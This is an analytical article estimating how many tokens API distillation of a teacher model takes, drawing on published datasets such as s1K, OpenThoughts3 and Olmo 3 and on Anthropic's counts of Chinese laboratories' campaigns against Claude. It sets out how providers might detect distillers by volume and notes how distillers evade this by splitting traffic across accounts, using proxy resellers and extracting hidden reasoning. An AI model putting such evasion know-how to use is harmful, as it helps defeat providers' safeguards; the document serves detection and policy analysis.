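# How many tokens distillation takes, compared with what heavy API customers use

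## What is counted, and why the size of a workload might matter

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions for customers. In API distillation, a developer instead distils somebody else's model, paying for access through an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model and receives its answers. Providers' terms of service have long forbidden customers from building competing models this way, and in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) the AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of doing so on a large scale.

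The developer gathers prompts, sends them to the teacher and stores the answers. A filter then removes wrong or useless answers, using a checker for maths, a test suite for code, or sometimes another model as grader. The developer trains the student on what remains by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training of an existing model on example prompts and answers. The student learns to predict only the tokens of the answer, with the prompt as context. Kim and Rush described the core of this method, training a student on a teacher's outputs, in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016). According to *SODA* (2026), a paper on a newer variant, it is still the dominant approach when the teacher is a closed model such as GPT-5 or Claude.

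The older method that gave distillation its name needs the teacher's probabilities as well as its text. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained the student to match the probability the teacher gave to every possible answer, including wrong ones. An image classifier shown a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability that is still many times larger than the one it gives "carrot", and such ratios carry a lot of information about how the teacher generalises. The student's distribution $p$ is trained to match the teacher's distribution $q$ by minimising a divergence $D(q \parallel p)$ at each token. An API customer sees only the token the teacher picked. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows that $q$ then puts all its probability on that token $y$, so the divergence becomes $-\log p(y)$ and the training is ordinary SFT. Hinton and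 colleagues observed that a student given the full probabilities can often learn from much less data. API distillation lacks that advantage and presumably needs more text to compensate.

Some of the output a distiller buys does not end up in an SFT dataset. Anthropic reports that laboratories also used Claude to grade answers and to write tasks for reinforcement learning (training in which the student learns from scores on its own attempts). In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3 and posts as natolambert, thinks these uses have had little effect so far. He thinks distillation has most of its effect in SFT and the neighbouring stage of midtraining. If Lambert is right, it makes sense to start by counting the tokens in SFT datasets, though counting only those will miss some of the traffic.

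### The units

A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that one token is about three quarters of an English word. Different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, which complicates comparisons, but less than the other problems do.

Anthropic gave the size of the campaigns it found in exchanges and accounts, not in tokens. An exchange is one request to a model together with its answer, and it can be almost any size. A sample usage record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for API customers, shows 1,261 tokens for one exchange. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, logged one software developer's work with Claude Code, a coding agent (a program that calls a model repeatedly to read, edit and test code). Those exchanges averaged about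 480,000 tokens, some 380 times as many. Lambert's Interconnects newsletter post on the accusations, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange to convert Anthropic's counts to tokens, which is reasonable but still a guess. The number of exchanges also depends on what counts as a request. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, traced 43 developers' use of coding agents and found that one instruction from a person led to 8.8 model calls on average.

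Most of those 480,000 tokens are the same text sent over and over. At each step the agent resends the whole conversation so far, including the files it has read. The provider keeps the processed form of the repeated opening for a few minutes and charges less when it comes round again; this is cached input. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists $8 per million tokens of fresh input, $40 per million tokens of output and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. The developer whom Peng and colleagues followed made 31,901 requests in 28 days, and the tokens divided like this:

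| Category | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Input read from the cache | 15,202,019,495 | 99.16% |
| Input written to the cache | 108,060,378 | 0.70% |
| Other fresh input | 980,326 | 0.01% |
| Output | 20,156,852 | 0.13% |
| Total | 15,331,217,051 | 100% |

One person's usage over four weeks was counted as 15.3 billion tokens, but the model wrote only 20 million of them. Output is commonly a small share of the total, though this case is extreme. The 43 developers in the trace by Zhu and colleagues sent 54.9 billion input tokens over several months, 52.6 billion of them cached, and received 187 million output tokens.

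Differences in how tokens are reported make the problem worse. The "input_tokens" field in Anthropic's API excludes everything that passed through the cache, so adding up that field for the developer above would give under a million input tokens instead of 15.3 billion. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, includes cached tokens in its input total, and Zhu and colleagues had to convert the two to a common basis before comparing them. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of traffic at OpenRouter, which passes requests from many users to many models, defines token volume as prompt plus completion. Where coding agents make up much of the traffic, such a total will consist mostly of reread text.

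Weighting the categories helps, but there is no standard set of weights. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) counts a fresh input token as two cached tokens and an output token as twelve. Weights based on the list prices of Claude Fable 5.2 would be 40 and 200. The same paper also reports a count that needs no weights, finding only 13 million tokens of new content in about 186 million raw tokens of coding-agent traffic.

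Many current models write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for it as output even though they never see it. In OpenAI's sample record, the model generated 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were hidden reasoning and 162 were text the customer could read. OpenAI says a request usually uses between a few hundred and tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that Anthropic also charges for all of the reasoning and returns at most a summary written by a different model. A distiller can therefore be charged for several times as many output tokens as it receives to train on.

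Generated tokens are all the tokens the teacher wrote for a dataset, and kept tokens are those that remained after filtering and were used in training. The provider meters all generated tokens, including those in discarded attempts. A customer who asks OpenAI's API for several answers to one prompt pays for all of them, and an older version of the API can generate candidate answers that it never returns.

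Finally, the size of a dataset is a one-off total, while a company's API use is a rate, quoted per day, week or month. Comparing the two requires knowing how long the dataset took to collect, which is up to the distiller.

### From a dataset to a volume

Distillation volume is the number of tokens, input and output together, that the teacher processed to produce a dataset. Three numbers give it:

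$$\text{distillation volume} = \frac{\text{kept examples}}{\text{share kept}} \times \text{tokens per request}$$

Suppose a developer keeps 100,000 examples after filtering, the filter passes a quarter of the answers, and each request takes 10,000 tokens. The developer must have made 400,000 requests, which used 4 billion tokens. At most 1 billion of those are in the finished dataset.

The share kept is often the least certain of the three, and halving it doubles the volume. The same dataset would have taken 1 billion tokens if every answer had been good enough, and 20 billion if only one in twenty had been. Tokens per request must include hidden reasoning. For an agentic example, where one attempt at a task takes a chain of model calls, this figure must be the total for all the calls, including repeated input. The formula leaves out grading by the teacher and unsuccessful trial runs, so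 the true volume was higher where a developer did much of either.

Four billion tokens is about 133 million a day over a 30-day month, or about 22 million a day over six months.

In the same example, the size of the dataset relative to ordinary use depends on which tokens are counted. In raw tokens, the dataset took about a quarter of what the one developer in the table ran through Claude in four weeks. But if the teacher wrote 8,000 of each request's 10,000 tokens, the dataset took 3.2 billion output tokens, about 160 times the developer's 20 million. Any claim that a distillation workload is large or small compared with ordinary use therefore needs to specify which tokens it counts.

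### Enough data to matter

A workload is capability-relevant if it yields enough data to produce a measured gain in the student. This is a low threshold, since the student can improve and still be much weaker than the teacher.

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five small open models on 200,000 answers from GPT-5-Chat. They limited prompts to 2,048 tokens and answers to 1,536, so the training text was at most about 0.7 billion tokens, and each model trained on it three times. GPT-4o then scored the models, and the results varied by model. On 500 held-out prompts from the same collection, Llama-3.2-3B improved clearly, from 44.0 to 47.6. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 48.7 to 49.2, which is weak evidence of a real change with only 500 prompts. On Dolly, a test set from another source, its score fell from 47.6 to 47.2.

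Ye and colleagues also trained the same Qwen model on the same teacher answers by a different method, which sets the student against a second model that tries to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. The two scores were then 50.8 and 48.5, with no extra tokens from the teacher. So the token count at which a workload becomes capability-relevant depends on the student, the test and how well the developer uses the data.

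Lambert, drawing on practice, similarly calls quantity "a pretty crude way to measure impact". Outputs from some teachers unexpectedly make a student worse, and an SFT dataset is only the start of a long process of further filtering and reinforcement learning. But quickly collecting outputs from the leading model in an area where the student is weak can greatly improve the student. The datasets that help most need not be the biggest, which makes it harder to catch distillation by its size.

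### Two observers

A provider can see how many tokens each customer account uses, when, and for what prompts, and it wants to find the few customers who are collecting training data. One tool is a volume threshold, a level of usage above which the provider reports, reviews or limits an account. The threshold must be low enough to catch distillers but high enough to avoid false alarms about legitimate customers who use the model a lot. The provider may also never see a distiller's whole workload in one place, because the distiller can split it among accounts or buy through a proxy reseller, which resells access to a model, often to users the provider does not serve.

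An inspector, by contrast, checks an agreement between states or companies that restricts the training of new models but permits commercial inference, the running of existing models for customers. This is difficult because collecting a distillation dataset is itself inference. A data centre that answers 400,000 prompts for a training set does much the same computation as one that answers 400,000 prompts for an insurance company. The inspector may also have no right to read the prompts, and may see only totals for a whole site.

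Volume is an appealing signal because providers already count tokens for billing, and checking a count doesn't expose anyone's prompts. Anthropic lists massive volume concentrated in a few areas among the hallmarks of distillation, along with repetitive prompts and content of obvious value for training. But volume can only single out a distiller if a workload big enough to affect a model's capabilities is also large compared with the legitimate use around it. If big customers use as many tokens in an ordinary month, or in an afternoon, a threshold low enough to catch the distiller will flag them too.

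## Token counts of published distillation datasets

Developers of open models often publish the data they distilled from a teacher, along with the student's test scores. Their recipes provide real values for the volume formula. Datasets meant for SFT contain about 5 million to 20 billion kept tokens, and the share of the teacher's output that was kept ranges from under 2% to all of it. The best documented recipes date from 2025 and mostly use teachers whose full reasoning traces the developers could read. Developers of the leading closed models now hide these traces, so the figures do not apply directly to those models.

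### From a thousand examples to twenty billion tokens

The smallest of these datasets, s1K, has 1,000 examples. To build it, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (*s1*, 2025) collected 59,029 questions, most of them mathematical, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. Dropping API failures and badly formatted items left 51,581. They then removed every question that either of two of Alibaba's open Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496. The final 1,000, or 1.7% of the original questions, cover 50 subject areas, and the selection favoured long traces.

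Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters, on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The model's score on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition for strong high-school students, rose from 26.7% to 50.0% (from 8 problems to 15). Its score rose from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions. Making the model continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped raised the AIME score to 56.7% without any more teacher tokens.

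s1K holds roughly 5 million tokens. This is an estimate from the student's behaviour, since a student tends to write at about the length of its examples. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, found that the s1 model's own answers averaged between 3,600 and 7,500 tokens, depending on the test and on whether the answer was right. At 5,000 tokens each, the formula gives

$$\frac{1{,}000}{0.017} \times 5{,}000 \approx 0.3 \text{ billion tokens,}$$

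or about sixty times what ended up in the dataset. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the discarded traces were shorter on average.

The next larger dataset is the one used for the small models that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released in January 2025 with R1, its open reasoning model. DeepSeek trained Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on about 800,000 samples. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) divides these into about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 samples for writing, role-playing and other general tasks. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the reasoning samples came from rejection sampling, in which a model writes several candidates and the developer keeps the best. Assuming 5,000 to 10,000 tokens per reasoning sample, which is a guess, the 600,000 samples came to 3 to 6 billion tokens.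 This estimate excludes the rejected candidates, because the number of candidates per kept sample is missing.

Muennighoff and colleagues list the distilled 32-billion-parameter model at 72.6% on AIME 2024, 94.3% on MATH500 and 62.1% on GPQA Diamond. Its AIME score is 46 points higher than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's, twice the gain from s1K. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek may have started from a different version of Qwen.

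OpenThoughts3 is better documented. Guha and colleagues used QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, to write 1.2 million answers: 850,000 in maths, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. They asked for 16 answers to each question and did not filter them, so the set contains at most 75,000 different questions. In a random subset of 12,000 examples with complete reasoning, the traces averaged 11,593 tokens. At that average, the whole set would hold about 14 billion tokens. They trained on traces of up to 16,000 tokens, so the total cannot be much above 19 billion.

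The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose average over twelve tests rose from 24.0 to 55.3. Scores for smaller subsets give a scaling curve:

| Examples | Teacher tokens (approx.) | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.0 | 70.8 | 24.6 | 36.2 |
| 12,000 | 0.14 billion | 34.0 | 84.0 | 45.6 | 40.7 |
| 100,000 | 1.2 billion | 54.3 | 89.0 | 51.0 | 43.7 |
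| 1,200,000 | 14 billion | 69.0 | 90.0 | 53.7 | 64.5 |

The AIME score rises by 15 to 20 points at each step, and each step after the first is roughly a tenfold increase in data. MATH500 and GPQA Diamond get most of their gain from the first 12,000 examples, while coding gets most of its gain from the last step. The rows come from separate training runs with different settings, and Guha and colleagues saw dips along the curve that retraining did not fully explain, so a difference of a few points between rows means little. Training on 100,000 of the same examples also helped a model outside the Qwen family, raising Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 43.2% to 83.8% on MATH500.

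The Olmo 3 SFT set is larger again, at 20 billion tokens according to Lambert's Interconnects post. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) built the version for reasoning models by taking prompts from OpenThoughts3 and other open collections, filtering them heavily and generating reasoning traces for them. After SFT the 32-billion-parameter model scored 73.5% on AIME 2024, but the gain from SFT is hard to isolate because midtraining had already included thinking traces, and Ettinger and colleagues tested the base model differently from the finished models.

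The extra data in the Olmo set seems to have helped the model do well on a wider range of tasks, judging by a comparison at the smaller size of 7 billion parameters. Olmo 3 7B after SFT and the OpenThoughts3 student scored almost the same on maths (57.6% and 57.2% on AIME 2025) and on LiveCodeBench (67.8% and 68.0%). On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, Olmo scored 77.9% and the OpenThoughts3 student 51.7%. The two started from different base models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

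SFT was also only the first stage. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning then raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo from 66.2% to 78.1% on AIME 2025, and from 37.0% to 68.1% on IFBench, a harder test of following instructions. In the natolambert post, Lambert uses this kind of result to argue that distillation matters less than it did before developers scaled up reinforcement learning.

Lambert puts typical SFT datasets at around a million prompts, and thinks a tenfold increase on the Olmo 3 SFT set, from 20 billion tokens to 200 billion, would be very reasonable. Synthetic pretraining datasets are much larger. Nemotron-CC, a corpus of web text that Nvidia released in 2024, includes about 1.9 trillion tokens written by language models, largely by rephrasing web pages. That is nearly a hundred times the size of the Olmo 3 SFT set.

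### Agent trajectories

Agentic training data consists of trajectories, each recording every message, command and result from one attempt at a task. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares strategies for building such data for coding and terminal work. For each strategy, the developers generated 10,000 trajectories with GLM-4.7, an open Chinese model, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them with a limit of 32,768 tokens per training example. Each set therefore supplied at most 328 million training tokens, about a fortieth as many as OpenThoughts3.

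The teacher processed far more than that, because an agent resends the conversation at every step. Suppose a trajectory grows evenly to a final length of $L$ tokens over $n$ model calls. The teacher then handles $L/n$ tokens in the first call, $2L/n$ in the second, and so on:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{k}{n}L = \frac{(n+1)L}{2}$$

If each trajectory takes 30 calls, which is an assumption, and reaches a final length of 32,768 tokens, the total is about 508,000 tokens per trajectory and 5.1 billion for the trial set. This raw count is more than 15 times the number of tokens the student trains on. Nearly all of the difference is cached input, so counting only new text would still give at most 328 million tokens.

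Failed attempts add to the token count. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for maths and search, says that 15,748 of 22,309 trajectories (71%) passed a verifier. At that rate, 10,000 successful trajectories would take about 14,200 attempts and 7.2 billion raw tokens. Some developers also discard successful attempts. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) describes a search agent trained on trajectories from DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5. When several attempts at a task succeeded, its developers kept only the shortest correct ones, to teach the student to search efficiently.

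Trajectories also make poor training data on their own. *ZGCM-1* reports that fine-tuning only on agent data made the model worse at interacting, and concludes that it needs general examples as well. It also reports that a mismatch in the format of tool calls did substantial damage. A developer who wants a good coding agent will therefore probably need general examples too, but these can come from existing open datasets.

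### From kept tokens back to distillation volume

The share of answers kept was the most uncertain term in the formula, but most published values fall in a narrow range. Guha and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet answer 10,000 coding problems, and 5,800 answers (58%) passed verification. They also had R1 classify 5,440 legal opinions, and 4,020 answers (74%) matched the expert label. Together with the 71% from *ZGCM-1*, these figures suggest that discarding incorrect answers usually less than doubles the number of tokens the teacher must generate. The share kept would be lower for harder problems.

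Muennighoff and colleagues kept only 1.7% of their data for s1K because they wanted to find the smallest set that would work. They did not require correct answers, and a grader judged only 53.6% of the final set correct.

Guha and colleagues tested whether filtering answers improves training. They generated 63,200 answers and tried several filters, training on 31,600 of those that remained each time. No filter clearly beat training on everything. In an earlier experiment with verified and unverified versions of a 114,000-example set, verification lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's average score from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised a 32-billion-parameter student's from 62.1 to 64.5. A developer training a large model therefore has somewhat more reason to discard answers.

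For OpenThoughts3, the share kept in the formula is 100%, so QwQ-32B wrote about 14 billion tokens for the dataset. The project also used models for much more than these final answers. In its first round of trials, the team compared 27 sources of coding questions, 21 of maths and 14 of science. They had R1 answer 31,600 questions from each source, which produced 1.96 million answers, more than the finished dataset contains. To choose the maths questions for the final set, they had GPT-4.1-mini answer 3 million candidates and kept the questions with the longest answers.

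| Use | Model | Requests | Tokens (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the final dataset | QwQ-32B | 1.2 million | 14 billion |
| First round of trials | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.96 million | 11 to 23 billion |
| Choosing maths questions | GPT-4.1-mini | 3 million | 1.5 billion |

The trial figure assumes that R1 generated 50% to 100% as many tokens as QwQ-32B, and the last row assumes 500 tokens per request. On these assumptions, the project used 27 to 39 billion tokens, two to three times the size of the dataset, not counting later trials of mixing, filtering and teachers. Most of the overhead was research that a developer copying the published recipe can skip. It was also spread over several models, so no single provider would have seen all of it.

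QwQ-32B took 22,000 GPU-hours to write the final answers, or about $44,000 at the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues use in their own accounts. Each trial set of 31,600 answers cost about $300 through DeepSeek's API, or roughly a cent an answer. Olmo 3 needed much more compute. Lambert mentions millions of GPU-hours for synthetic data, though that figure covers more than SFT and involves different hardware.

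### Teacher work that leaves little text behind

s1K has only 1,000 examples, but building it took about 100,000 grading requests. To find out which questions were too easy, Muennighoff and colleagues ran two Qwen models on about 50,000 questions and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each attempt with the reference solution. At an assumed 1,500 tokens per request, the grading used 150 million tokens, half as many as Gemini's traces. Claude also sorted questions by subject, but none of its output is in the dataset.

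Grading for reinforcement learning can use far more tokens, because the student produces new attempts throughout training. A run that grades 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens at each of 1,000 steps would send the grader 10 billion tokens. If the grader returned only a score for each attempt, the developer would store a few million tokens. Lambert doubts that laboratories use the strongest closed models this way, because such graders are messy and cost too much. At Anthropic's list price for Claude Fable 5.2, $8 per million input tokens, the input for this run would cost $80,000, so cost alone would not stop a large laboratory from running it. A frontier run would be bigger, and a grader that reasons before scoring would cost more.

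Creating tasks also takes many requests per stored token. For its chemistry questions, OpenThoughts used Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to transcribe textbook pages. GPT-4o-mini then extracted the questions, rewrote them so that each made sense alone, and filtered them twice. This produced 46,200 questions, or a few million tokens if each is about a hundred tokens long. In reinforcement learning, the student can attempt the same task many times, producing training text each time. Lambert says that prompts are now often the hardest part to get, especially those with an environment in which an agent can act. A small number of teacher tokens may therefore be more useful as tasks than as answers, although none of these recipes measures that gain separately.

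In on-policy distillation, the newest method, the student writes the answer, and the teacher only gives its own probabilities for each token the student wrote. Training then works as in the original method of Hinton and colleagues, but on the student's text. *SAIL* (2026) describes a version with several specialist teachers. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that, in a similar version, the student matched or beat the strongest teacher in most domains. The *SAIL* version compares full distributions, so it needs the teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and teacher and student must split text into tokens in compatible ways. An API that returns only text does not provide those probabilities, so the method is mainly for developers who hold the teacher's weights.

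### Whether more imitation data helps

One objection to counting tokens is that more imitation data may not make a student more capable. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) reports that open models trained on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data copied ChatGPT's style but closed little of the gap in ability. Later recipes use long reasoning on hard problems, and their gains appear on tests with checkable answers, where style does not affect the score. The 12,000-example subset of OpenThoughts3 contains a similar amount of data, about 140 million tokens, and training on it more than doubled the student's AIME score.

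Muennighoff and colleagues also trained on all 59,000 of their examples, which worked hardly better than training on the 1,000 they had selected. The full set scored 53.3% on AIME 2024 and 92.8% on MATH500, against 50.0% and 93.0% for the selected 1,000. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the true difference there could be anywhere from 13 points worse to 20 points better with the full set. A random 1,000 from the same pool scored only 36.7% on AIME, so careful selection helped about as much as 58,000 extra examples. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned to reason in pretraining and that fine-tuning merely activated the ability.

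Three datasets used R1 as the teacher and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student. On AIME 2024, the score was 56.7% with 1,000 examples (the s1K questions, answered again by R1), 63.3% with 17,000 and 72.6% with 800,000. On MATH500 and GPQA Diamond, the student trained on the smallest set scored highest by a few points, but the prompts and test settings differed, so these small gaps are not informative. Using 800 times as much data brought a clear gain only on AIME 2024.

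Smaller students seem to need more examples. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on OpenThoughts3 was still improving on many tests at a million examples, although its scores had levelled off on the easier maths sets and never improved on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. Data quality still mattered at that scale. The same model averaged only 42.1 after training on another dataset of 1.4 million examples, against 55.3 with OpenThoughts3.

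The choice of teacher can matter more than any plausible change in the amount of data. Guha and colleagues trained a student on 31,600 coding examples from QwQ-32B, and it averaged 44.2 on eight tests. With the same number of examples from Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model, it averaged 29.0, slightly below the 31 it scored before training, partly because the Phi model often left out the tags that mark a block of code. QwQ-32B was also a better teacher than R1, even though R1 scores higher on the tests. A student trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers to the s1K questions scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 56.7% for students trained on answers from R1 or Gemini. Lambert reports that in work on Olmo and OpenThoughts, too, the best teacher was often a smaller, unexpected model.

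Long traces account for much of the token count, and they appear to be necessary. Guha and colleagues cut the self-correction out of 12,000 traces, which shortened them from 11,600 tokens to about 330, and the student's average on four tests fell from 51.4 to 26.3. When they kept only traces under 2,048 tokens, the average fell to 34.2, though this also left fewer examples. The student averaged about 37 on the same tests before distillation, so training on either short version seems to have made it worse.

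Closed models are harder to distil when they hide their reasoning. s1K was possible because Gemini showed its reasoning traces at the time, though Google later hid them. According to Lambert, laboratories that distil closed models for SFT get around the API's intended behaviour to extract the reasoning, because the data would otherwise be very hard to train on. Ye and colleagues used 200,000 short GPT-5-Chat answers without reasoning and got only small gains.

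For a narrow task, very little data can be enough. Guha and colleagues had R1 classify each of 2,000 Supreme Court opinions five times as conservative, liberal or neither, for a total of 10,000 requests. They kept the 7,360 answers that agreed with expert labels and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. Its accuracy rose from 27.1% to 82.8%, compared with 73.9% for R1 itself. Using R1's majority answer in place of the expert labels gave 81.9%.

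### Tokens against gain

| Dataset | Teacher | Examples | Kept tokens | Share kept | Student | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1K | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | about 5 million (estimate) | 1.7% | Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024: 26.7 to 50.0 |
| GPT-5-Chat answers | GPT-5-Chat | 200,000 | at most 0.7 billion | unknown | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-4o's rating: 44.0 to 47.6 |
| R1 distillation set | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 3 to 6 billion for reasoning (estimate) | unknown | Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024: 26.7 to 72.6 (rough baseline) |
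| OpenThoughts3 | QwQ-32B | 1,200,000 | about 14 billion | 100% | Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024: 15.0 to 69.0 |
| Olmo 3 SFT set | unknown | unknown | 20 billion | unknown | Olmo 3 32B | AIME 2024: 73.5 after SFT, no comparable score before |

The token counts for s1K and the R1 set are the least reliable, because they rest on assumed trace lengths and could be off by a factor of two. Agent trajectories are now the most commercially important use of closed models, but the available figures are an upper limit on the size of a trial set and the share of trajectories kept in a different project. The estimate of raw volume also depends on a guess about the number of calls. The student models in the table are small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and a gain from 5 million tokens in such a model is weak evidence of how many tokens would improve a model already close to its teacher.

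## What providers and governments have counted in known campaigns

Outsiders cannot see what data a commercial laboratory trained on, so most figures for API distillation come from the companies that own the teacher models. In 2026 Anthropic published counts for six Chinese companies. The largest was over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba in three months, probably between 0.3 trillion and 4 trillion tokens. Even the low end is 15 times the size of the Olmo 3 SFT set. However, the counts come from one side of a dispute and are weak evidence of how much the data improved any model.

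### The disclosures

In February 2026, Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. On 10 June it sent two US senators a letter about Alibaba. The letter's figures appear in a Reuters story published by Euronext, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), has the largest counts. It gives new figures for Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, and the first figures for Zhipu (which trades as Z.AI outside China) and the phone maker Xiaomi.

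Google identified over 100,000 prompts in a campaign that seemed intended to copy its Gemini models' reasoning in languages other than English. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory that is the US government's main statement on such campaigns.

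| Source | Laboratory | Period | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | not given | over 150,000 | about 24,000 for all three laboratories |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot | not given | over 3.4 million | hundreds |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | not given | over 13 million | not given separately |
| Anthropic's letter, June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June (45 days) | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 |
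| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July (92 days) | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the peak |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July (92 days) | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | not given |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
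| Anthropic, September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |
| Google, 2026 | unknown | unknown | over 100,000 prompts | unknown |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026 | six companies | since at least late 2024 | "millions" | unknown |

The two Alibaba counts overlap, so adding them would count many exchanges twice. Of the 45 days covered by the June letter, 36 also fall within the September report's period. If the letter's 28.8 million exchanges were spread evenly, about 6 million took place in April, before the report's period, and the total from 22 April to the end of July would be about 157 million.

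Together, the two counts also suggest that the campaign sped up. If 23 million exchanges took place between 1 May and 5 June, the other 128 million took place in the remaining 56 days, an average of 2.3 million a day compared with 640,000 in the earlier period. But Anthropic may also have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after it wrote to the senators, and the counts alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

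Other apparent growth is uncertain for the same reason. The count for DeepSeek rose from 150,000 exchanges in the February disclosure to 12.1 million in two weeks of July, about 80 times as many. But Anthropic was also looking harder by then, and the February figure has no dates, so the rates can't be compared.

SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges for the February and June disclosures, but the four company counts it lists add up to 45.35 million. The smaller total apparently uses Anthropic's rounded figure of 16 million for February, when the three counts add up to 16.55 million. SCSP also reports about 49,000 accounts, the sum of 24,000 and 25,000. That sum may count some accounts twice, since Anthropic found that different laboratories sent requests through the same accounts.

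### What the exchanges were for

Only some of these exchanges produced answers for a student model to imitate. In the best-documented case, Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over 3 million exchanges from ten days in June. Most of these were used to clean up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected, and one cleaning program accounted for 770,609 of them.

Moonshot's count includes requests from its own customers. In one ten-day period, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers to the customers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek also forwarded customers' requests. Customers wrote these prompts for their own purposes, so a laboratory would probably discard more of the answers than if it had chosen the prompts itself.

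Xiaomi took conversations between users and its own models and sent them to Claude. It used Claude to produce data for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, to rebuild the software environments that developers had been working in, and to judge answers. Trial runs also add to the traffic. Before its main campaign, one laboratory made over 12,000 test requests, most of which failed to get what it wanted.

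Alibaba's campaign comes closest to what people usually mean by API distillation. Alibaba saved Claude's written reasoning and converted it into SFT data for its Qwen models. The share of exchanges it kept is unknown. If it kept between half and three quarters, as published recipes that discard wrong answers do, 75 to 113 million of the 151 million exchanges would remain. But many of these were probably single steps in longer agent tasks, so the number of complete examples would be much smaller.

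### From exchanges to tokens

In the Interconnects post, Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimates that the February counts for Moonshot and MiniMax come to 150 to 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would add at most 4 billion.

The table applies Lambert's two values and a lower value of 2,000 to the dated campaigns. The lower value suits a short question with a few hundred words of reasoning and answer.

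| Campaign | At 2,000 tokens | At 10,000 tokens | At 25,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, May to July | 0.3 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 3.8 trillion |
| Moonshot, May to July | 46 billion | 230 billion | 575 billion |
| DeepSeek, 14 days | 24 billion | 121 billion | 303 billion |
| Zhipu, 17 days | 7 billion | 34 billion | 85 billion |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 0.8 billion | 4 billion | 10 billion |

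For agent tasks, which Alibaba targeted along with software engineering, Lambert's range looks about right as a count of raw tokens. The trajectory worked out for OpenThoughts-Agent, with an assumed 30 model calls and a final length of 32,768 tokens, came to about 508,000 raw tokens. Each call therefore handled 17,000 on average:

$$\frac{508{,}000}{30} \approx 17{,}000$$

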